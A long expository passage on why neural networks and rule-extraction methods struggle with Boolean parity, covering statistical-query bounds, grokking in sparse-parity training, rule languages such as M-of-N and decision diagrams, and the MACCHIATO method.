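Gaussian elimination can learn little besides parity, though. Of the 2²⁵⁶ functions of eight bits, it can represent only 256. A single wrong answer among the examples can also corrupt its whole solution. For the parity of a few bits hidden among many, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that even a very small rate of wrong answers is believed to make the problem hard for every method, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this.

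### Learning from averages

Most learning methods adjust a guess according to how well it does on average, rather than solving equations, and parity provides almost no signal for those adjustments. The parity of eight bits cannot be predicted from only seven of them, so a learner that has correctly guessed seven of the eight relevant bits is right on half of the inputs, the same as one that has guessed a single bit. Barak and colleagues note that the accuracy of a guessed subset cannot show which of its bits are correct unless the whole subset is correct.

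Computer scientists make this precise with a model in which the learner never receives individual examples. It can only request averages over them, such as how often the answer is 1 when bit 3 is 1, and each reply may be off by a small amount. These requests are known as statistical queries. (They are requests for averages over the data, unlike a query to a trained network, which asks for its answer on one input.)

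The lower bound comes from counting. The correlation between a test and a parity is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so the squares of one test's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. No test can therefore have a correlation above 0.1 with more than 100 of them. If replies may be off by 0.1, a reply of "no correlation" rules out at most those 100 candidates. Three relevant bits among 50 give 19,600 candidates, so the learner may need about 200 tests. If any subset of the 50 bits is possible, it may need about 11 trillion.

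Each random example still rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so around 15 would usually narrow the 19,600 candidates down to one or two. A learner restricted to averages therefore has enough data but can't use it efficiently. The bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because that method combines individual examples exactly.

Parity is hard for backpropagation because each update averages over a batch of examples. According to Barak and colleagues, a constant level of noise in those averages means that any network needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n to a power proportional to k, where k is the number of relevant bits among n. This supports Thornton's suspicion that backpropagation depends on statistical associations. It does not explain the failures on small tables, because eight bits have only 256 subsets, few enough to try one at a time.

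### What gradient descent does with sparse parity

Barak and colleagues also tested how close ordinary training comes to that limit. They hid two, three or four relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30 and trained many kinds of network on fresh random examples. The networks ranged from two-layer ones with up to 1,000 hidden units to a single unit with a wave-shaped response, and batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. Nearly every combination learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 attempts, with at least one of four learning rates. Transformers and the smallest possible two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16.

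For most of a run the error did not improve, and then it fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that this was not a random search eventually getting lucky. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, but in a million trials none of their networks succeeded near the start. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its initial weights, and hardly on which examples it received.

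Their explanation begins with a hidden unit that weights all the bits equally, so it computes a majority, responding when most of them are on. Each weight's update depends on the correlation between this response and a parity. For a relevant bit, this is the parity of the other relevant bits, and for an irrelevant bit, it is the parity of that bit and all the relevant ones. A majority correlates more strongly with the parity of a few bits than with the parity of slightly more. With two relevant bits among five, for example, the correlation is three times as large for the relevant bits as for the others, so the relevant bits' weights change more.

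This gap shrinks quickly as the problem grows, and detecting it takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. Training can still use it to amplify the right bits gradually while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. The signal comes from a unit that depends weakly on every bit at once, and a nearly right subset still gives none.

Barak and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly on a fixed, fairly small set of examples, which is closer to Thornton's experiment. The networks first fitted their examples while failing on new ones, and only much later began to get the new ones right, a delay known as grokking. Thornton's title is too sweeping, because backpropagation can generalise on parity, at least when few bits matter. In Thornton's experiments it may have had too few examples or too little training time.

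Sparse parity is an easier test in one way, because every combination of the relevant bits appears many times in training and the learner only has to identify those bits. In the parity of all eight bits, each withheld row is a combination absent from training.

### Networks trained on part of the table

González tested that harder case in the 2017 thesis by training networks on part of the eight-bit table and checking their answers on the rest. The last column is a rough estimate of how a learner would do if it copied the answer of one neighbouring row, based on the previous section's argument about neighbours.

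| Share of the table used for training | Network's accuracy on unseen inputs | Estimate for copying a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| 25% | 42.6% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| 75% | 69.4% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 92.3% | 5.0% |

Trained on a tenth of the table, the networks did about as badly as copying would. With half, they were still below chance but well above the estimate for copying. With nine tenths, they got about 24 of the 26 missing rows right. In that last case, an average of seven of each missing row's eight neighbours were in the training data, all with the opposite answer, so the networks can't have been relying on similarity and must have learned something about parity.

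This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Thornton's networks made errors with only one row missing, so either the larger table or some difference in the networks must have mattered. If success came only by luck, as Damper supposed, it should not rise so steadily as the training set grows from half the table to nine tenths. Still, networks need far more examples than Gaussian elimination, which would have finished after about 18 rows. With 192 rows, the networks were still wrong on three unseen inputs in ten.

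Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, had more success with about half the table, training small transformers on 963 of the 2,048 possible strings of 11 bits. The task was running parity, in which the network gives the parity of all the bits so far after each bit. Ma counted an answer as correct only if all 11 outputs were right. Of 30 runs, Ma analysed 24 in which accuracy on the unseen strings rose above 80 per cent and later fell below 50 per cent. Accuracy in these runs first rose above 80 per cent after 51 to 168 passes through the data. In 20 of the 24, it climbed back above 80 per cent before training ended.

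A network that gets four fifths of the unseen strings completely right has clearly generalised, but running parity is much easier to learn than parity alone. Each output is the XOR of the previous output and one new bit, and the training data include the correct answer at every stage. Clark and Thornton recommended this kind of teaching in stages. González's networks were given only one answer per input, so they had to learn any intermediate steps without being shown them. Ma also used a different kind of network and longer strings, so the two experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the extra answers.

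Ma's analysis also separates what the examples determine from what the network has learned. Suppose the answer for each string is the XOR of some function of its first five bits and some function of its last six. This is a weaker assumption than parity, since the two functions could be anything. Each example then gives the XOR of the values of one of the 32 possible first parts and one of the 64 possible second parts. If 10110 and 00011 both appear with the same second part, their two answers show whether they have the same value. Once the examples link all 96 parts, directly or through other parts, they determine the answers for all 2,048 strings.

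Ma found that this happened in about half of random samples once 205 new strings were added to an initial 64. The 963 strings were connected throughout training. So under that assumption, the examples still determined the right answer when a run's accuracy collapsed, and the network had moved away from it. Even the runs that recovered did not return to exactly the function they had computed before. The rules extracted from such a network would therefore depend on when training stopped.

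### An extractor has more than examples

Damper's argument depends on the learner having only the seen rows. C4.5 had only those rows when it worked without the network, and it is fair to say that they did not determine the rest.

An extraction method starts with a network that already computes parity. In the 2017 extraction experiments, the networks had learned the whole table, so their weights determined the answer for every row, including the rows withheld from the extractor. Of the 2¹²⁸ functions that fit half the table, the network computes only one. One could identify it without guessing what the experimenter intended, either by working it out from the weights or by running the network on the missing inputs.

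A weaker form of Damper's objection does apply to DeepRED, which uses neither of those options, because a hidden unit could in principle do anything on an input outside the sample, just as parity could have an exception in a missing row. But any non-constant first-layer unit is more likely to be on for one value of some bit than for the other, and C4.5 can use this type-1 regularity. On the hand-built network, the activations for 150 inputs were enough to recover all 256 answers.

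The objection again applies fully if the network was trained on only part of the truth table. González's networks were right on 45.9 per cent of the unseen inputs after training on half the rows. Rules that described such a network faithfully would repeat its mistakes, so failure to extract parity from it would not show a flaw in the extraction method.

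## Whether the fault lies in the rule language and the search

Parity can be stated in one English sentence, but the correct rule set that DeepRED extracted from the hand-built network has 1,024 conditions. Zilke and colleagues attributed this length to the form of their rules, and they also suggested replacing C4.5 with another rule learner. These are different faults, since a rule language may have no short way to write a function, or it may have one that the search fails to find.

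### What eight-bit parity costs

Flat rules, whose conditions test only input bits, cannot describe parity more briefly than DeepRED did. If a rule leaves out a bit, it holds for two inputs that differ only in that bit. One is odd and the other even, so the rule is wrong for one of them. Every rule must therefore test all eight bits, so it covers a single input, and the 128 odd inputs need 128 rules. For the same reason, a decision tree must test all eight bits on every path, so it has 256 leaves.

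Much of that tree is repetition. After four tests it has 16 separate branches, although all that matters about those four bits is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An ordered decision diagram also tests bits one at a time, in a fixed order, but it merges branches if the remaining bits determine the output in the same way. For parity it needs one node to test bit 1 and two for each later bit (one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far"), or 15 in total.

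| Description of parity | Size for 8 bits | Size for n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rules | 128 rules, 1,024 conditions | 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules |
| Decision tree | 256 leaves | 2ⁿ leaves |
| Nested ANDs and ORs, without names | 64 mentions of a bit | n² mentions, if n is a power of 2 |
| Rules with named intermediate concepts | 14 rules, 28 conditions | 2(n − 1) rules |
| Ordered decision diagram | 15 test nodes | 2n − 1 test nodes |
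| "At least k" rules | 8 rules, plus 1 to combine them | n + 1 rules |
| Two-input XOR gates | 7 gates | n − 1 gates |

The units differ, so the table exaggerates some of the gaps. For example, each "at least k" rule lists eight bits, and the nine rules contain 72 conditions in total. The ninth rule requires at least five of eight conditions to hold: "at least 1", NOT "at least 2", "at least 3", NOT "at least 4" and so on up to NOT "at least 8". Exactly four hold when the number of 1s is even, and five when it is odd.

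Still, flat rule sets and trees for parity double in size with each added bit, while rule sets with named intermediate concepts, decision diagrams and XOR circuits grow by a fixed amount.

### Why names matter

Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, use five-bit parity to show what named concepts save. The flat version needs 16 rules. With names for the parity of the last two, three and four bits, eight rules are enough. The eight-bit version starts like this:

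- bits 7–8 are odd if bit 7 is 1 AND bit 8 is 0, OR if bit 7 is 0 AND bit 8 is 1
- bits 6–8 are odd if bit 6 is 1 AND bits 7–8 are even, OR if bit 6 is 0 AND bits 7–8 are odd

Five more pairs of rules, each adding one bit, complete the description. It uses only AND, OR and negation, so a language without XOR can still describe parity briefly, as long as it can define a concept once and refer to it again.

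Substitution removes the names by replacing each concept with its own rules. If one starts from the rules for bits 1–8 and replaces the concepts in turn, each step doubles the number of rules, because "odd" and "even" each have two, and adds a condition to every rule. The number of conditions grows from 4 to 12, 32, 80, 192, 448 and 1,024. The brackets that Zilke proposed keeping would limit this growth. Each input appears twice in a two-input XOR written with AND and OR, so when the bits are combined in pairs, the number of appearances quadruples at each of the three stages and reaches 64.

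Names help only when each named concept can be written briefly. In the counting network, the unit for "at least 4 of 8" needs 70 flat rules. All eight units together need 255 rules containing 1,024 conditions, the same number of conditions as in the flat rules for parity. Describing the network's hidden layer in flat rules therefore gains nothing, even though the network is easy to explain in words.

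Keeping the names instead of substituting would have prevented the six timeouts in the 2017 experiment, but it would not have made the rules accurate. The rules for the first hidden layer were inaccurate before substitution started, and substitution does not change what a set of rules computes. A different rule language could have made the rules more accurate only by making the hidden units easier to describe.

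### Rules that count

M-of-N rules, the "at least M of N" form that Towell and Shavlik used, might work for a network that counts. They fit the counting network exactly because all the weights into its hidden units are already equal.

Learning such a rule should also take fewer examples. On eight bits there are at most 34,992 M-of-N rules, even counting those with negated conditions, compared with 2²⁵⁶ Boolean functions. A learner that considers only M-of-N rules has far fewer wrong candidates to exclude, whereas C4.5 must learn the same unit's behaviour separately in many leaves.

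Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, describes an M-of-N rule as a threshold unit whose inputs all have the same weight. A single M-of-N rule cannot express XOR because each condition counts in only one direction, so turning on a particular bit can never make the rule true in one case and false in another. But layers of M-of-N rules can express every Boolean function, since "all N of N" is an AND and "at least 1 of N" is an OR.

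Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) builds a decision tree that can use M-of-N rules as its tests. A node can check whether at least M of N conditions hold, whereas a node in C4.5 tests one bit. With M-of-N tests, a tree for eight-bit parity needs only nine leaves, one for each possible number of 1s.

But TREPAN builds each test greedily, starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time while the information gain improves. On the complete parity table, any test on seven or fewer bits has zero gain, whatever M is. "At least 4 of 8" has a gain of about 0.06, but to reach it the search would first have to go through seven tests with zero gain, containing one to seven conditions. It would therefore miss a short answer that the rule language can express.

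Trained networks may also lack units that count so neatly. Odense searched for M-of-N rules to describe individual units in several deep networks and found that generally only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. This result depends partly on Odense's measure of complexity, the length of the equivalent flat rule set, which counts "at least 4 of 8" as 70 rules. Odense accepts that the M-of-N form may be simpler. But a compact rule can still be hard to read, and Odense gives the example of one that requires 37 of 106 conditions.

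### Learning the intermediate concepts

Johannes Fürnkranz, who co-wrote the 2017 study, has since argued that rule learners should invent intermediate concepts themselves. In *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (2020), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues say that later rules must be able to use the results of earlier ones, and that the learner needs a way to judge a rule for a concept that the training data do not mention. Neural networks meet the first requirement with their layers and the second with backpropagation. According to the paper, no leading rule learner could produce rule sets of this kind.

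They also describe a failed attempt from the same year, which trained alternating layers of AND rules and OR rules one layer at a time and passed each layer's predictions on to the next. Every rule had to predict the final answer directly, which prevented the method from discovering complex intermediate concepts. In eight-bit parity, for example, "bits 7–8 are odd" is an essential step, but it predicts the parity of all eight bits no better than chance, so a learner that judges rules by how well they predict the final answer will discard it.

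Beck and Fürnkranz therefore trained all the layers together. Their rule networks also alternate AND and OR layers, and each connection is either present or absent. A greedy procedure adjusts the connections using small batches of examples. They used the same procedure for networks with one hidden layer and for deeper ones, so that any difference in performance would come from the structure. The deeper networks did better on both artificial and real data, although neither kind quite matched the best existing rule learners.

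This supports the idea that layered rules can be easier to learn, but parity, the paper's opening example, is a much harder case than most. A network with every link of the chain except the one for bit 1 is right on only half of the inputs, so a greedy procedure guided by accuracy would score it no higher than a constant answer.

Readers may not benefit from every intermediate concept, either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that structured rules are easier to understand only if the intermediate concepts mean something to the reader. It cites a study that encouraged participants to give such concepts meaningful names but could not confirm that this helped. For example, "Bits 7–8 are odd" is clear to someone who knows that the function is parity, but it might look like an arbitrary combination of two bits to anyone else.

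### Networks whose units are logical connectives

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to make the network a formula. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1 and defines x AND y as max(0, x + y − 1) and x OR y as min(1, x + y). These give the usual results when x and y are bits. A network unit can compute these functions exactly, but its weights must be −1, 0 or 1, its bias must be a suitable integer, and its output must be clipped to the range 0 to 1. A weight of −1 negates an input. If every unit has this form, one can read the formula directly from the connections.

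Each weight in such a unit has a fixed sign, so one unit cannot compute XOR, but three can. Two units each check whether one particular bit is 1 AND the other is 0, and the third takes the OR of their outputs. Eight-bit parity takes seven XORs, so it fits into 21 units. Writing the network as a single formula again repeats bits, because each unit's formula is substituted, in brackets, into the formulas of the units it feeds. The result contains 64 occurrences of the input bits.

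The difficulty is getting the weights to whole numbers. Leandro compared three training methods, first on truth tables for two short formulas. The most successful method recovered one formula exactly in 1 of 10 runs and the other in 5 of 10. The other two methods always reached whole numbers, but the result was usually a poor formula or even a constant answer.

Leandro also used the MONK problems, three standard tests based on descriptions of robots. On the third, one run found a two-feature rule that was 97.2 per cent accurate. (The symbol ⊕ in that rule stands for Łukasiewicz OR, though many authors use it for XOR.) The second MONK problem is the closest to parity, because its rule is that exactly two of six features have their first value. The best method averaged 70.4 per cent on it, while always giving the same answer scores 67.1 per cent. Rules can be extracted exactly from these networks,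 but the search for a rule then takes place during training, where it often fails.

### MACCHIATO

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) changes both the rule language and the search. Its method, MACCHIATO, learns a Boolean function from part of its truth table and writes it as a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates. It then builds a neural network that computes the circuit exactly. Rule extraction starts with a trained network instead, but one could use MACCHIATO as a pedagogical extraction method by giving it the network's answers as examples.

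MACCHIATO starts with the guess that the answer is always 0 and corrects it in stages. Each stage works as follows:

1. It estimates the influence of every bit, which is the share of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the output. In "(1 AND 2) OR 3", bit 3 has an influence of 3/4, because it matters unless bits 1 and 2 are both 1. Bits 1 and 2 have an influence of 1/4 each. The estimate comes from pairs of examples that differ in only that bit.
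2. It selects the most influential bits, up to a limit K that the user sets.
3. It groups the examples by their values on the selected bits and gives each group its majority answer. Groups that are tied or empty become "don't care" entries. Espresso, a logic-minimisation program from the 1980s, turns this small table into a short set of flat rules, filling the "don't care" entries in whichever way helps.
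4. It joins these rules to the current guess with XOR, which reverses the guess wherever the rules return 1.

From the second stage on, MACCHIATO applies these steps to its errors, using a function that is 1 where the current guess is wrong. The new guess is wrong exactly where the new rules mispredict whether the previous guess was wrong. The process ends when the guess fits all the examples, when no bit has any estimated influence, or when it reaches a maximum number of stages. The limit K keeps Espresso's work small, since a table for six bits has 64 entries while one for 20 bits has more than a million.

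MACCHIATO then compiles the circuit into a network with five layers after the input. The units are rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them can compute an AND or an OR of any number of bits. To combine the stages, the network counts how many of their rule sets return 1. If that count is s, it then calculates

s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …,

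which is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. MACCHIATO thus uses a version of the counting network to join its corrections. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the network and the circuit agree on every Boolean input, so the job of each small group of units is known from the start. Further training may destroy this agreement.

### What the guarantee covers

Agreement between network and circuit says nothing about whether the circuit is right on unseen inputs. For that, Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a separate bound. With high probability, the share of the truth table that MACCHIATO gets wrong is at most

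C √( m (2ˢ + S ln(eB / S) + ln(m / δ)) / T ).

Here B is the number of input bits, T the number of examples, m the maximum number of stages, δ a small allowed probability of failure, and S the number of bits that matter at any one stage. C is a constant whose value was not calculated. The bound contains 2ˢ rather than 2ᴮ, so irrelevant bits add little to the number of examples required.

The bound requires accurate influence estimates at every stage and a clear gap between the bits that belong in the selection and the rest. Each stage must also use fresh examples, which the practical version does not. Finally, the function each stage has to learn must depend only on the selected bits, of which there are at most K.

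This last condition means the target itself can depend on at most K bits, because the target is the function to learn at the first stage. A single accurate stage would then be enough. A more general bound covers targets with more relevant bits, but it adds the smallest error that any function of the selected bits could have.

### Results on random functions

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested MACCHIATO on functions that depend on a few randomly chosen bits, with a random output for each combination of those bits. They compared it with Espresso applied to the whole table at once and with ordinary trained networks of the same size as MACCHIATO's. They averaged the accuracies over 20 functions.

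| Bits | Relevant bits | K | Examples | MACCHIATO | Espresso alone | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 | 84.2% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 76.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
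| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | All 1,048,576 | 91.8% | Timed out | 100% |
| 21 | 10 | 8 | All 2,097,152 | 90.4% | Timed out | 100% |

MACCHIATO did best when examples were scarce, especially when K was large enough to include every relevant bit. It was also much faster than Espresso alone on large tables. With 23 bits it took about one second, compared with 578 seconds for Espresso alone, which did not finish within three hours on the two complete tables. Accuracy in the test with K = 8 fell from 99.3 to 53.8 per cent when Ghoukasian and Kratsios selected bits at random instead of by influence.

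The two complete tables give the clearest evidence about the search. MACCHIATO was trained on every input but still got 8 to 10 per cent of the answers wrong after up to 20 stages, because K was smaller than the number of relevant bits. An ordinary network learned both tables perfectly in under half a minute.

A stage that leaves out relevant bits also scores higher on random functions than on parity. If six of eight relevant bits are known, each combination of their values has four possible random outputs, one for each setting of the other two bits, and the majority answer is right for about 69 per cent of them on average. MACCHIATO's first stage scored 72.3 per cent on the complete 20-bit table. On parity, it would score 50 per cent.

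### MACCHIATO on parity

Ghoukasian and Kratsios did not test parity, but one can work out what their method would do. A bit's influence is the fraction of inputs on which flipping it changes the answer. In sparse parity, this is exactly 1 for relevant bits and 0 for irrelevant ones, so a single pair of examples that differ only in that bit is enough to classify it. Information gain, which measures how well a bit predicts the answer on its own, is zero for both kinds of bit.

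MACCHIATO solves sparse parity in one stage if K is at least the number of relevant bits and the examples include every combination of those bits. The conditions on the gap and the number of bits hold as well as possible.

The weak point is the supply of neighbouring pairs, meaning inputs that differ in a single bit. A random sample of T inputs, each B bits long, contains about T² / 2ᴮ⁺¹ such pairs for each bit. With 1,000 examples of 12 bits, that is about 122 pairs per bit. With 4,000 examples of 23 bits, it is slightly less than one, which explains the poor result in that test. Sparse parity among 30 bits would take about 46,000 examples for an average of one pair per bit, whereas Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 30.

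For the parity of all eight bits, however, every influence is 1, so the ranking cannot separate the bits and MACCHIATO selects the first K. Suppose that K is 7 and that the examples are the complete table. Each of the 128 groups then contains one odd and one even input, so every group is tied and the whole small table becomes "don't care", for which MACCHIATO returns 0 everywhere. The guess does not change, so every later stage repeats the first and accuracy stays at 50 per cent. A smaller K gives the same result, because each group still contains equal numbers of odd and even inputs.

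The guarantee does not cover this case, because there is no gap between the influences of the selected and unselected bits. The more general bound does not help either, because even the best function of seven bits is wrong on half of the inputs.

With K = 8 and the complete table, the first stage does find parity, but as 128 flat rules with 1,024 conditions. XOR joins only separate stages, and there is only one, so the new connective goes unused. The compiled network would have 276 units. If a single row is missing, MACCHIATO makes the same mistake as C4.5:

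- If the missing input is odd, all its neighbours have the answer 0. No rule can extend to it without covering one of them, so it gets 0.
- If it is even, Espresso can shorten the rule for one of its neighbours by letting that rule cover the gap, so it gets 1.

Yet MACCHIATO's language can express a much shorter answer. Eight single-bit corrections joined by XOR are exactly parity, and the network compiled from them would have 57 units. MACCHIATO cannot find these corrections because none of the first seven improves the guess, which stays right on half of the inputs.

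Eight influences of 1 are enough to show that the function is parity or its opposite. If flipping any bit always changes the output, the output must alternate as the bits are turned on one by one. MACCHIATO uses the influences only to select bits, not to make this inference.

### Whether adding XOR presupposes the answer

Adding XOR to a rule language and then testing it on parity arguably builds the answer into the method. Parity is repeated XOR, so success would be weak evidence that the method could discover an unfamiliar structure.

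However, AND and OR are also choices, and nineteen of the twenty functions in the 2017 study are built from them. If including XOR presupposes parity, then flat rules presuppose those nineteen functions. No language could be neutral, because any language has short descriptions for only a tiny share of functions. There are 2²⁵⁶ Boolean functions of eight bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of up to 100 binary digits.

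Ghoukasian and Kratsios defend their choice by appealing to ordinary language. They argue that AND is basic to everyday reasoning and that people often understand "or" as exclusive, as in "coffee or tea?". They left out majority because "most" does not always mean "more than half" and because people judge such statements more slowly and less accurately.

The argument for XOR works for two options but not for eight. With three or more inputs, XOR is true when an odd number of them are true, while a person offered coffee, tea or juice would expect to choose exactly one. Leaving out majority is also a problem, because a single MACCHIATO stage would again need 70 rules for "at least 4 of 8".

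The objection is much weaker if the rule language allows definitions. XOR then takes two rules to define and adds almost no length when reused. Rommens and colleagues make a similar point about translating between descriptions of a system. If the rules are unrestricted, a fixed translator adds at most a constant to the length. Flat rules are unusual because they don't allow definitions. Allowing them would be a modest change that favours no particular function, and it would reduce parity from 128 rules to 14.

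Even if a rule language can name intermediate concepts, the search still has to find them. C4.5, TREPAN and MACCHIATO build their answers in steps that must each improve the fit, but a partial answer to parity does not improve it. Gaussian elimination avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the answer is a parity. An extraction method could also get concepts from the network itself, since a network that computes parity must already contain intermediate steps. Those steps help only if they are simple enough to describe one at a time.

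## Whether a trained network contains parity in separable parts

The hand-built network was easy for DeepRED because it already divided parity into blocks of two bits. If ordinary training does not build such blocks, the 2017 failure may be due more to the network than to the extraction method. González and colleagues leaned towards this explanation. They trained fully connected networks of the same shape with backpropagation and found that most of the logic was in the first-layer rules.

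A trained network of the same shape could compute parity by counting. The first hidden layer of the hand-built network has eight units, exactly as many as a counting network needs for eight bits, and the later layers could combine their results. Little about parity would lead training to favor pairs, since all eight bits play the same role and there are 315 ways to group them into pairs and then into fours. A block for one pair also doesn't reduce the error until the other blocks are in place.

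This makes the pairwise structure look unlikely, but finding out what networks learn instead requires looking inside trained ones.

### From a thousand units to six or eight

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks to compute the parity of three of 40 input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and learned from 1,000 random examples. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that help fit the examples stay large. Accuracy on new inputs stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to 100 per cent, a pattern called grokking.

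To find out which hidden units produced the answers, Merrill and colleagues removed units in order of the size of their incoming weights, starting with the smallest. They looked for the smallest group of remaining units that still gave the same answer as the whole network on every input in a chosen set, and called this group the active subnetwork.

The active subnetwork was large while the network classified only its training examples correctly. When accuracy on new inputs jumped, the subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude, ending with 6 units in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two. From then on, the subnetwork alone could reproduce the full network's outputs on the test inputs, while the other units together did so less and less well. Merrill and colleagues got similar results with weaker weight decay and with four relevant bits.

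Until shortly before the jump, the weights of the final units were on average about as large as those of the other units. They then grew rapidly, while most of the other weights decayed towards zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

They also warn against calling the dense stage pure memorisation. In a separate experiment, transformers they trained on addition scored above chance on new sums even before grokking. Their score matched the accuracy of swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer among the training examples.

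The sizes 6 and 8 may indicate what the sparse subnetworks compute. Three relevant bits have eight combinations, so a network can compute their parity with eight hidden units, each active for one combination. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do it with six. Four units detect the four odd combinations, and two broader units cover the even ones. The broader units are sometimes active for odd inputs too, but the exact detectors override them through the output weights. In both designs, the hidden layer resembles a rule set with one unit for each rule.

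If the networks learned this, C4.5 should be able to describe their units. A unit that turns on for one combination of three bits computes an AND, and a test on any of the three has an information gain of about 0.14. But the only evidence is that the sizes match, and Merrill and colleagues call the interpretation speculative. They also mention a smaller, four-unit network that uses the sum of the three bits, as a counting network does, but their training runs do not seem to have found it.

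The 2017 network cannot have computed eight-bit parity by using one unit per input combination, because that would take 256 units, or 128 for the odd inputs alone, and its first hidden layer had 16. Small networks may have to count the inputs that are on, as those of Rumelhart and colleagues did, while a layer of 1,000 units is large enough to give a few combinations a unit each.

### When to prune

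Pruning a network during the dense stage looks risky. The units that will later compute parity contribute little to the answers at that point, so a method that deletes units with little effect may delete them. This is an inference from the results of Merrill and colleagues, who did not study the best time to prune before extracting rules.

González and colleagues may have started pruning at about this stage, because they began once a network had fitted its whole truth table, which it can do with a dense solution. However, the retraining after each attempted deletion may have given the network time to reorganise, though with fewer and fewer connections available.

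Waiting too long seems less harmful. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how widely a network spreads its computation at different points in training. Their main task was addition modulo 31, in which the sum starts again from 0 after 30. They calculated

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n (a₁² + … + aₙ²)),

where n is the number of units in the layer and aⱼ is the overall size of the weights leaving unit j. The result is 1 if all the units have equally large outgoing weights and 1/n if only one unit has any. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of units.

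The measure was 0.997 when the network first fitted its examples. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time accuracy on new inputs reached 95 per cent, and it changed by at most 0.05 after that. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports the same order of events on a task from physics. Many units in that network became inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, and its structure changed only slightly once it had generalised. The main drawback of pruning late would therefore be the extra computing time, although further training can also make a network worse, as it did when Ma's networks lost the parity function again.

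When a network is trained on the complete truth table, there are no new inputs on which to measure its accuracy, so another signal is needed, and the number of inactive units might work. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that this number falls quickly while a network memorises its examples and later rises again, and that the rise could help predict when the network will generalise. It is an open question whether the same would happen in a network trained on every row of a parity table.

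### The same computation in few units or many

Whether a solution is sparse depends partly on the training method. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31. When they used backpropagation with Adam, a standard method for setting the size of each weight update, the first layer had about 154 effective units, and about 84 of its 256 units were nearly unused.

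Sager and colleagues then made a single change, rescaling the learning signal before each update so that it was the same size for every unit in the first layer. The network still solved the task by representing the numbers as angles and adding the angles, but now it had about 254 effective units. Its accuracy on new inputs was 97.6 per cent instead of 99.8. The change had a similar effect on sparse parity, where the networks generalised without a delay.

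The proposed explanation for the difference is that weight decay pulls every unit's weights towards zero, and a unit stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to counteract this. In ordinary training, some units receive too weak a signal and drop out of use, whereas all units stay in use when they receive signals of the same strength.

This means that the function alone does not determine how many hidden units rule extraction has to describe. Networks that concentrate the computation in a few units are easier to prune, while those that spread it out are more robust to losing units at random. An extraction method could therefore do worse on one of two networks that compute the same function in the same way, because of the optimiser used to train it.

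### Six ways to compute XOR with two units

Two-bit XOR is small enough for researchers to list the solutions that training finds. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden units on it, starting from different random weights. In 296 of them the error fell practically to zero. These networks formed six groups, and Theiss and colleagues give an exact formula for a typical member of each. In words, the formulas amount to this:

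| Networks | One hidden unit | The other hidden unit | The output depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | On for 11 | On for 00 | The sum of the bits |
| 34 | Rises with the number of 1s | On for 11 | The sum of the bits |
| 34 | Rises with the number of 0s | On for 00 | The sum of the bits |
| 83 | On for 10 | On for 01 | The difference between the bits |
| 32 | Rises with the number of bits that match 01 | On for 01 | The difference between the bits |
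| 25 | Rises with the number of bits that match 10 | On for 10 | The difference between the bits |

The most common solution has the same "both" and "neither" units as the blocks of the hand-built parity network, so training can produce one of those blocks, at least when only one is needed. But training was almost as likely to produce units for "only bit 1 is 1" and "only bit 2 is 1". A rule extractor would correctly return different intermediate concepts for these two networks.

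An extra layer can make the parts easier to separate. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares XOR networks with one and two hidden layers on continuous inputs. In the network with two hidden layers, the first divided the inputs into discrete regions, much as it did in networks trained on AND and OR, and the second computed the XOR. The network with one hidden layer had to do both at once, and its activity followed a more complicated pattern.

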